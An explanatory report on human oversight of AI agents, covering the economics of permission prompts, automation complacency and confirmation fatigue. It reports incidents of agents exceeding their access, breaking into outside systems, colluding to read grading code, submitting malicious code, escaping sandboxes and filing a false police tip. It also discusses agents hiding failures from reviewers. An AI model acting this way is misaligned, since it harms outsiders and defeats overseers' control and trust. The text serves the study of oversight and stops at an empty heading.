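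The third reason is that users have an incentive to watch a more capable model less closely, because it can work productively with more autonomy and more powerful tools. Anthropic says its own staff came to use Mythos Preview more widely as it proved more reliable than earlier models, often giving it greater access and interacting with it less often.

Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide to explain how these effects combine. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

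In the previous section's worked example, each prompt before the better model's commands lost 17.5 cents, because only one command in 10,000 was harmful and a mistake cost $500.

Suppose the user now trusts this model with a live customer database, where a mistake costs $50,000. If the user still catches half of the harmful commands and a prompt still costs 20 cents, its net value is:

0.0001 × 0.5 × $50,000 − $0.20 = $2.30

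The prompt is worth having again, and is worth far more than the 5 cents it was worth with the old model. The new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but because it has wider access, each one costs a hundred times as much. Without any review, the expected loss per action therefore rises from 50 cents to $5. With these numbers, a prompt pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than $4,000.

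Anthropic argues that greater scope and capability *can* outweigh greater caution. Whether they do depends on the numbers in the formula, and Anthropic doesn't publish estimates of the damage from each model's failures. It judged the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for previous models. It observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and the most severe all involved earlier versions of the model. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower.

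A later decision by Anthropic reflects this argument. Opus 5 runs with classifiers that hand some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves slightly worse. It still judged the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's less capable Sonnet line. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the alignment risk at very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

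Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the mountain guide comparison. They argue that the risk comes from people depending on a machine, whereas the comparison treats it as a matter of trust between a human expert and a client. The comparison also makes the risk seem voluntary, since nobody has to climb a mountain. They suggest an aircraft as a better comparison, with the public as the passengers and AI as the engine and, to some extent, the plane.

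The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, because a large airliner may fail less often than a small plane and still kill more people when it does. The aircraft comparison does change who carries the risk. A climber chooses the guide and the route, but colleagues with branches on the shared server never chose the agent that might delete their work. The programmer who decides to skip a prompt is partly deciding for them. The comparison also suggests a different remedy, because passengers rely on others to inspect the engine instead of doing it themselves before each flight.

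### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved outsiders who had even less say than those colleagues. All of them came to light through tests or internal use at AI developers and testing bodies, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's agent will misbehave, but better evidence of how far a capable agent can reach.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI, quoted in *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), said that five agents also built on other agents'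 work to run commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The formula assumes that actions are independent, which is badly wrong for agents that can communicate. Once one agent finds a way past a barrier and tells the others, the chance of harm rises for all of them at once. A low error rate for a single agent is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a thousand such agents.

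The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about attacking, its answers often described it as harmful.

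This is strong evidence against inferring good conduct from good judgment, because the model could often give the right answer about the attack and still carry it out. The setting was unusual, however. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic points out that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, but still calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

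Anthropic found similar problems when it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed; this one involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The three incidents from the scan amount to about one in 47,000 transcripts, a small chance of a harm that the affected outsiders had no opportunity to refuse.

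A broader disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In one of these cases, access mattered far more than capability. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic's smallest line, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. An agent needs very little skill to fill in a web form, so keeping a weaker model doesn't protect anyone if it has open access to the internet.

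The known damage from these incidents was small, so defenders of fewer prompts can fairly say that the incidents alone don't establish a risk of large harms. But the outcomes depended partly on which systems the agents happened to reach and what they did there, and the people running them controlled neither. The incidents support stronger oversight without showing that it should mean a prompt at each step, since having a person approve every action would hardly have been practical with 1,200 agents.

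### Whether limits on access can contain the damage

The best reply to the argument about size is that harm grows only if access grows, and people decide how much access to give. A more capable agent with read-only access to a database can't corrupt the records, however badly it misjudges the task. If the owner can keep the worst likely loss from a mistake at $500, the better model's prompt again loses 17.5 cents.

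Anthropic's engineers largely agree, and treat limiting the damage as the central engineering problem. They write that a tight boundary lets people relax oversight inside it. For example, a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to the live system. The same goes for an agent that writes code in a disposable copy of a project, or analyses a spreadsheet when the original is safe elsewhere. Users can drop most approval prompts for this work, and doing so becomes more reasonable as models improve.

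Limiting an agent's access also makes it less useful, as Anthropic's own products illustrate. When Claude runs code in the company's chat product, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot access the user's own files. It can do minimal damage there, but also only a minimal range of work. Claude Code runs on the user's machine with access to its files, command line and network, because a coding agent has limited use without them.

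For some tasks, the dangerous access and the useful access are the same. An agent that repairs a failing online service has to be able to change the service, so it can also break it. An agent that answers customers has to be able to send messages it can't take back. In the branch clean-up, permission to delete old branches also lets the agent delete the wrong ones. The team could reduce the damage by limiting the permission to branches with certain names or by keeping backups, but if the agent can't delete anything, the programmer has to do the job.

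The reply also depends on access staying the same when the model improves. In practice, people buy better models to give them bigger jobs. Anthropic's engineers say they use agents more widely because, once an agent can do the work of a person or a team, holding it back means giving up enough benefit to favour deployment, provided they can make the product safe. Access therefore tends to grow with capability, although it doesn't have to.

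Capable agents also sometimes gain access that nobody gave them. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several public websites. An agent like this may be able to reach more than its owner gave it access to.

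Well-built limits seem to hold much better than carelessly built ones. Outside testers found an early version of Mythos Preview highly capable of escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes. When tested on a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, it found no new way out. But owners don't always know whether their sandbox has flaws. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner of Anthropic saw the model read files beyond its sandbox. The partner investigated and discovered that the previous model had already used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

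This leaves confirmations with a smaller but more valuable role. In the branch clean-up, the agent could start with a read-only credential for the server and draw up its list without asking for confirmation. A better model would do this faster and more accurately. The confirmation prompt should come when the programmer gives the agent permission to delete branches.

If the wrong deletion would cost $50,000, that prompt is worth $2.30 by this calculation, assuming the programmer catches half of the harmful commands. Anthropic measured a catch rate of only 13.6% among paid testers. At that rate, the prompt is worth 48 cents, and asking pays only if a mistake would cause more than about $14,700 in damage.

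## Automation complacency: why people watch reliable machines less closely

Decades of research on pilots and plant operators suggest that people check a machine less when it has usually been right, a habit researchers call automation complacency. The worked examples so far are therefore probably too generous in assuming that a user is as good at catching a new model's mistakes as an old model's.

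### Complacency and similar failures

Suppose the programmer with the old branches approves a deletion they should have refused. Several different failures could explain this:

- Automation complacency: the agent's last forty lists of branches were correct, so the programmer doesn't open this one.
- Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice: the programmer notices a branch that looks active but approves its deletion because the agent labelled it stale.
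- The vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over time when little happens: the programmer has been reading lists for an hour and would have caught the mistake in the first ten minutes.
- Loss of situation awareness, or knowledge of what is currently going on: the programmer reads the list carefully but has lost track of which versions customers still run.
- Loss of skill: the programmer has not managed branches by hand for a year and no longer remembers how to tell merged work from abandoned work.

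These failures overlap but need different remedies. Rest helps a tired reviewer but won't restore a lost skill.

### The ironies of automation

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks the designers could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

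Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A permission prompt has the same weakness, since a user can click "yes" without taking in the command.

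Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the designers chose a computer because human judgment was inadequate, since the operator then has no good basis for overruling it.

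This argument seems too strong for AI agents. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and the programmer can test whether the main version already contains a branch's work without understanding how the agent chose that branch. The argument applies better to actions whose quality becomes clear only later, such as a change to a system that many other programs depend on.

Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has probably already gone wrong.

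Operators also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. She also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

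The last irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. On this view, users of AI agents should spend some of the time they save from fewer approval prompts on staying able to step in.

### Experiments on reliable and unreliable machines

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested complacency with a flight simulation. Twenty-four adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed fuel by switching pumps, and watched four gauges for faults. They did the first two tasks by hand, while a computer handled most of the faults.

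Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The participants knew that the computer could miss faults and that their job was to catch the ones it missed.

For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

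In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the computer caught no faults. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

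*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in all, on how well people catch the misses of a computer that monitors gauges. When the computer's reliability was constant, people became substantially worse at catching its misses after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

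So people were able to see the faults, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. This is a problem for agents, because much of their appeal is that the user can do something else while the agent works. Research on driving supports this. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concludes that drivers who take up other tasks are less aware of the situation than when they drive manually, both with adaptive cruise control, which still requires them to watch the road, and with highly automated driving, which lets them look away.

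In the constant-reliability group of the 1992 experiment, people whose computer caught 87.5% of faults did not monitor it significantly better or worse than people whose computer caught 56.25%, which doesn't fit the usual account of complacency. The experiment therefore shows that consistent reliability reduces checking, but not that higher reliability does. It was also a weak test of higher reliability, because the more reliable computer missed only two faults per block, leaving participants few chances to show how well they were watching. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance with a computer between 99% and 100% reliable.

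*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it worse, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was poorest on the most demanding displays.

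Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same two studies. It adds that the second included a test in which the automation failed only once across three sessions. That resembles using a very reliable agent for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. The effect of complexity also matters because stronger agents write more ambitious commands, so a user may have to read a harder command after a longer run of good ones.

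Some of the decline may come from the rarity of errors rather than from trust in machines. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) found that people looking for a target in a series of images missed it more often when few of the images contained one. If the same holds for proposed commands, a reviewer will miss a larger share of the harmful ones as they become rarer, even if the reviewer has no opinion of the agent.

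People also differ in how complacent they become. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes a study in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring and at one of the manual tasks. They also scored higher on a measure of boredom proneness. The average detection rate may therefore be misleading for a team that relies on one person for all its approvals.

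### When the machine chooses the action

Machines can also improve by taking over more of a job. A medical system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment itself. Each successive stage leaves the doctor less to do, even if the system is equally reliable at all of them.

Across 18 experiments, routine performance improved as the degree of automation rose, but people became less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation broke down and they had to resume the task by hand. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, on a scale from −1 to 1. Results varied, and some experiments found no such decline.

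The negative effects were most likely when a machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. Most permission prompts come after an agent has selected an action. An agent that lists the age and owner of each branch is still analysing information, which is safer. Once it proposes a command to delete 30 of them, it has selected an action, and the programmer only has to accept or refuse.

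Researchers disagree about how far such experiments apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the experiments can be used to predict performance in reasonably complex systems, because they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. Unlike a volunteer watching four gauges, a programmer supervising an agent knows the project, cares about the result and can investigate a strange command. But the programmer may also supervise agents for months, and participants in the 1992 experiment became complacent within half an hour. The detection rates probably don't apply to people supervising AI agents, but they may well also watch a consistent agent less closely while doing other work.

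### Practice, instructions and taking turns

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training people to pay attention, adding "please review carefully" to a prompt, or asking a second colleague to approve it is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

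They explain both failures mainly through attention. Someone with several tasks has to leave some unwatched, and it is easy to stop watching a machine that seems to be working. The same choice can produce an error of omission, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, or an error of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice without looking at the information that contradicts it.

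If people attend mainly to the work they do themselves, giving them back some of the automated work should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, studied arrangements that move a task between person and machine as conditions change. Monitoring improved whether a model or the operator's own performance determined the changes. For the branch clean-up, a rough equivalent would be for the programmer to sort the branches by hand now and then, though this would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

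In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute blocks of manual and automated work. They found no significant loss of skill when people returned to manual work. But during the automated blocks, people reported only half of the automation's occasional deviations on the joystick task and a quarter of those on the fuel task. Attention can therefore lapse within minutes, though any loss of skill probably takes much longer.

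### From control rooms to AI

In the experiments so far, the machines did narrow tasks such as detecting faults. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua varied the quality of an AI system that helped recruiters assess job applications. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and could end up less accurate than those with a worse one. Their situation is close to that of a user whose agent has just improved, although the recruiters were judging recommendations rather than approving actions.

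Mitchell and colleagues describe similar habits among programmers who supervise coding agents. Experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan without reporting it, or when nobody wrote a test for the part that broke.

Expertise helps only partly, because experts also rely too much on AI, especially on tasks slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Fluent writing and citations can mislead people into thinking an answer is accurate. Better models write more fluently, so these signals may become less useful as users come to rely on them more.

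There is less direct evidence that supervising agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking sustained AI use with weaker critical thinking and pattern recognition, and initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But brain activity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a dangerous command, and a person may think less while using a tool without becoming less able to think. Showing a lasting loss of skill would require testing people without the tool, before and after months of use.

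### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues draw the strong conclusion from this evidence that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument is roughly that an agent takes over the work that taught its user to judge such work, so the user has fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare alternatives and gradually gets worse at both. The user then approves the agent's work more readily, and the serious failures that most need human judgment come after long periods with little practice.

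Training could make automation complacency worse. Developers often use people's reactions to evaluate agents and train models. If they count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training can favour whatever prompted it, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. An agent that could predict what its user won't inspect might also choose plans or explanations that hide its failures.

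This feedback loop is plausible, but its strength depends on how developers use approvals. A developer who regularly compares approvals with an independent check of the same actions could detect that users were approving bad work and stop rewarding that work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such audits. Their argument about lost skill would hold even if developers never trained on approvals.

Their remedies are aimed partly at the product and partly at the employer. Three of them follow closely from the older research.

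An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. In the branch clean-up, the team might occasionally add an obviously active branch to the list, with a safeguard that prevents its deletion. A programmer who missed it would take a break, change tasks or get more training. Planted errors also let the employer directly estimate how often reviewers catch errors, which ordinary approvals cannot show.

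Bainbridge warned against a related idea, artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about the planted errors might reduce this problem, since they could then separate these tests from the agent's real record. It is uncertain how much the extra errors would sharpen attention. Wolfe's results suggest that more frequent targets should help, but in the 1992 experiment people with seven faults to catch per block did no better than those with two.

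Rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, limits how long anyone spends approving a machine's work and may keep some skills in use. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long or high-stakes supervision into shifts. But a new supervisor would need time to learn what the agent had been doing, as did the plant operators who arrived before their shift.

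Regular practice without AI addresses loss of skill most directly. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems. A programmer could practise on a copy of the shared server, where a wrong deletion would do no harm.

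These measures take time, and some have other drawbacks. Tracking how quickly employees approve actions, or how often they disagree with an agent, is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse to judge productivity. If employees know managers want to see disagreement, they may refuse a few harmless commands to appear careful. Users may also dislike the tools that keep them attentive.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They show that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's finding that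 experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often is consistent with some adaptation.

Better explanations and logs may only partly solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that users have stopped giving. An explanation can also be wrong, or make users trust the agent more than they should. These limits seem to apply to long accounts of an agent's reasoning, but a tool that shows the names of the 30 branches instead of the pattern that matches them reduces the work of checking.

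The remaining objection is that vigilant oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems behave as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They add that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. The incidents of July 2026 support their caution about current agents. But someone could accept all of this and still think safer agents need less human attention.

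### When it makes sense to check less

Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be sensible. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those that are likely to fail or would do great damage if they did. In his work on optimal sampling, the psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency, because even someone who checked as often as they should would miss some failures. To call somebody complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than the best strategy would require.

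Similarly, an older definition in NASA's manual for classifying reports of aircraft incidents described complacency partly as an "unjustified assumption" that a system was in a satisfactory state. A user who knows that an agent makes one harmless mistake in 10,000 actions, and skips the review, is not complacent by this definition because the assumption is justified.

The 1992 experiment is partly open to this objection. The instructions told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so those who rarely looked at the gauges may have been doing what the researchers asked. But the variable-reliability group had the same instructions and caught more faults, with no significant loss on the other two tasks. The constant-reliability group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on those tasks. People sampling optimally would also have checked more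 often when the computer missed seven faults per block than when it missed two, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between those subgroups.

For users of AI agents, the harder problem is knowing how often to check. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 1,000, a user would have to check about 3,000 independent actions properly and find no harmful ones. Few people check that many before they start to relax. A good record may also stop being relevant when the developer releases a new model or the user gives the agent a different kind of work.

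Users learn faster when mistakes show up quickly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that programs can check much software work automatically and that errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it, and in long-term planning, early errors can compound while there is no correct answer to compare against. Checking less is therefore easier to justify for a programmer whose earlier code has worked than for a lawyer whose clients have not yet complained.

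### How much of the gain complacency takes away

A simple count shows what is at stake. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and its user catches 80% of them. A better model then cuts the rate of harmful actions to 0.1%, but the user pays less attention and catches only 14%. That figure is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among paid testers, though their result doesn't show that a better model would cause such a fall. For every 10,000 actions, the numbers are:

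| Agent and user | Harmful actions | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, attentive user | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better model, equally attentive user | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Better model, complacent user | 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Complacency removes more than a third of the improvement, since the number of missed harmful actions falls by 11.4 instead of 18. The complacent user misses more than four times as many as they would if they had stayed as attentive as before. Even so, only about 9 harmful actions get through, down from 20. The user is better off unless each missed action does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as before, which could easily happen if the agent also gets wider access.

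The result is different for a user who reviewed the older model very carefully. If the user caught 95% of its harmful actions, 5 got through, and switching to the better model and paying less attention raises that number to 8.6. A model that proposes a tenth as many harmful actions can lead to more missed ones only if the user previously caught more than 90% of them. Below that level, no more harmful actions would get through with the better model and no review than with the older model and review.

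The user in the table would have trouble noticing that their attention had dropped. They used to catch 80 harmful actions in every 10,000 and now catch one or two, so the agent may seem almost 60 times safer when it is only 10 times safer. Unless someone traces damage from the missed actions back to the agent, this impression gives the user a reason to check even less.

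## Confirmation fatigue: what happens when people are asked too often

Even a user who distrusts an agent can stop reading its prompts. Suppose a programmer knows the agent that cleans up branches gets one command in ten wrong. If it asks for permission 200 times a day, the programmer will probably read the first few commands closely and skim most of the rest. Confirmation fatigue means that people check each prompt less carefully because they have seen so many.

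Automation complacency grows out of a machine's good record, whereas confirmation fatigue can occur even with an unreliable agent. In practice the two are hard to separate, because each harmless prompt also gives the user a reason to trust the agent. But a better model won't prevent confirmation fatigue if it asks for confirmation as often as the old one did.

### Why people stop reading prompts

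Confirmation fatigue comes from habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A programmer reads the command the first time a permission prompt appears. By the fiftieth prompt, they recognise the box by its shape and click to approve without reading the command. This saves effort, and approving is nearly always the right answer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of every 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and an automatic reviewer refused 7 of those. If the reviewer judged them correctly, a person answering the same prompts would have seen about a hundred acceptable requests for every one worth refusing.

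Habits also carry over from one product to another. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested different versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, presumably because they had already clicked through many such agreements. Even if an agent rarely asks for confirmation, its users may therefore have learned from other software not to read the requests.

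According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval prompts during a task put a heavier mental burden on users than any other mechanism the paper examined, yet 15 of the 21 systems it covered use them.

### Browsers, hospitals and Windows

Studies of browser warnings suggest that people can keep paying attention to some interruptions. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that people saw during ordinary browsing. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users past about a quarter. People more often ignored warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites. Firefox users continued past a third of these and Chrome users past 70%. Firefox users may have seen fewer repeat warnings because the browser could remember an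 exception permanently, but the two browsers' certificate warnings also looked different and took a different number of clicks to dismiss, which could also explain the gap.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts they received from hospital software about problems such as drug interactions and allergies. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since an alert can be true of a drug in general but irrelevant to the patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker and colleagues (2017), comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of prompts. It found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, while workload in itself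 had no clear effect.

Windows is the closest precedent for AI agents because Microsoft first asked users for confirmation very often and then relaxed the default. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which dimmed the screen and asked for approval before any program made a system-level change. Often the user had just started that program, so the prompts did not involve a capable automated system that users might come to trust too much.

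In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, according to company figures in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of the operating system. Software makers then rewrote programs that had requested more access than they needed, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. After the first major update, the share of sessions with a prompt was down to a third.

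Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update, so they did not start refusing more of the prompts that remained. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs that Microsoft was testing, 83% could explain the prompt, which suggests that poor wording had been a large part of the problem. But the test measured understanding, and someone who understands a prompt may still approve the wrong program.

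For Windows 7, Microsoft kept the old setting as an option but made one with fewer prompts the default. Windows still prompted users before programs changed the system, but usually not when users changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan explained in *Update on UAC* in February 2009 that Microsoft had concluded each prompt becomes much less useful as the number of prompts grows. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session.

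Microsoft compared the two settings on a test version of Windows 7. With the old setting, about one in 7 sessions had more than two prompts, compared with one in 24 with the quieter default. The company found no meaningful difference in how often malware reached people's machines. This is useful evidence that the extra prompts did little to protect people, but DeVaan doesn't give the number of participants, and the researchers counted only the malware that Microsoft's own software removed.

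Critics soon noticed a flaw in the quieter default. The UAC level was itself a Windows setting, so a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn the prompts off without triggering one. Microsoft at first defended the design, but later announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that any change to the UAC level would require confirmation. After removing many prompts of little value, the company added one where a silent change would have disabled all the others. DeVaan also wrote that the best protection against malware was to give people accounts without administrator rights, which limits the damage however they answer a prompt.

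### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, when Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, it published the largest direct test of how people answer an agent's prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

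Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply the following overlap:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
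|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, or about 5% (right-hand column). Having these testers back up the reviewer would have raised the detection rate from 89% to 89.6%.

The evidence of fatigue is that testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's performance stayed the same throughout.

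This fits confirmation fatigue, but other factors could have contributed. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have tended to click faster or had different tasks. They had also worked longer and seen the agent behave well more often, so tiredness and complacency could explain some of the drop.

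Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to files that weren't theirs.

That last possibility seriously limits the study. A programmer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment can even be sensible. But people usually take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a change it wanted to make, and clearly dangerous commands may be easier for an automatic reviewer to catch than subtle ones.

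The study also had no group that saw fewer or clearer prompts. It compared a machine with a person answering frequent prompts, so it can't show how well the same person would have done with five well-written prompts a day.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from real projects rather than an artificial setting, but a model judged the severity, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

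### The cost of a needless prompt

The formula for the value of a prompt, p × d × H − c, leaves out the prompt's effect on later ones. Suppose a programmer answers 50 routine prompts, and the agent then proposes a mass deletion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, repairing the damage would cost $20,000, so the expected loss without review is $20. A programmer who would refuse 17% of harmful commands prevents $3.40 of that loss on average, and one who would refuse 5% prevents $1.

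If the 50 routine prompts caused the whole drop, they cost $2.40 in lost protection for this one deletion, or about 5 cents each, on top of the 20 cents of time each one takes. With ten such deletions later in the day, the loss would be about 48 cents per routine prompt, more than twice the cost of the time. The true effect is uncertain because the two detection rates come from different testers. Still, a prompt can reduce total protection even if it takes only seconds and might catch something.

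### How users avoid being asked

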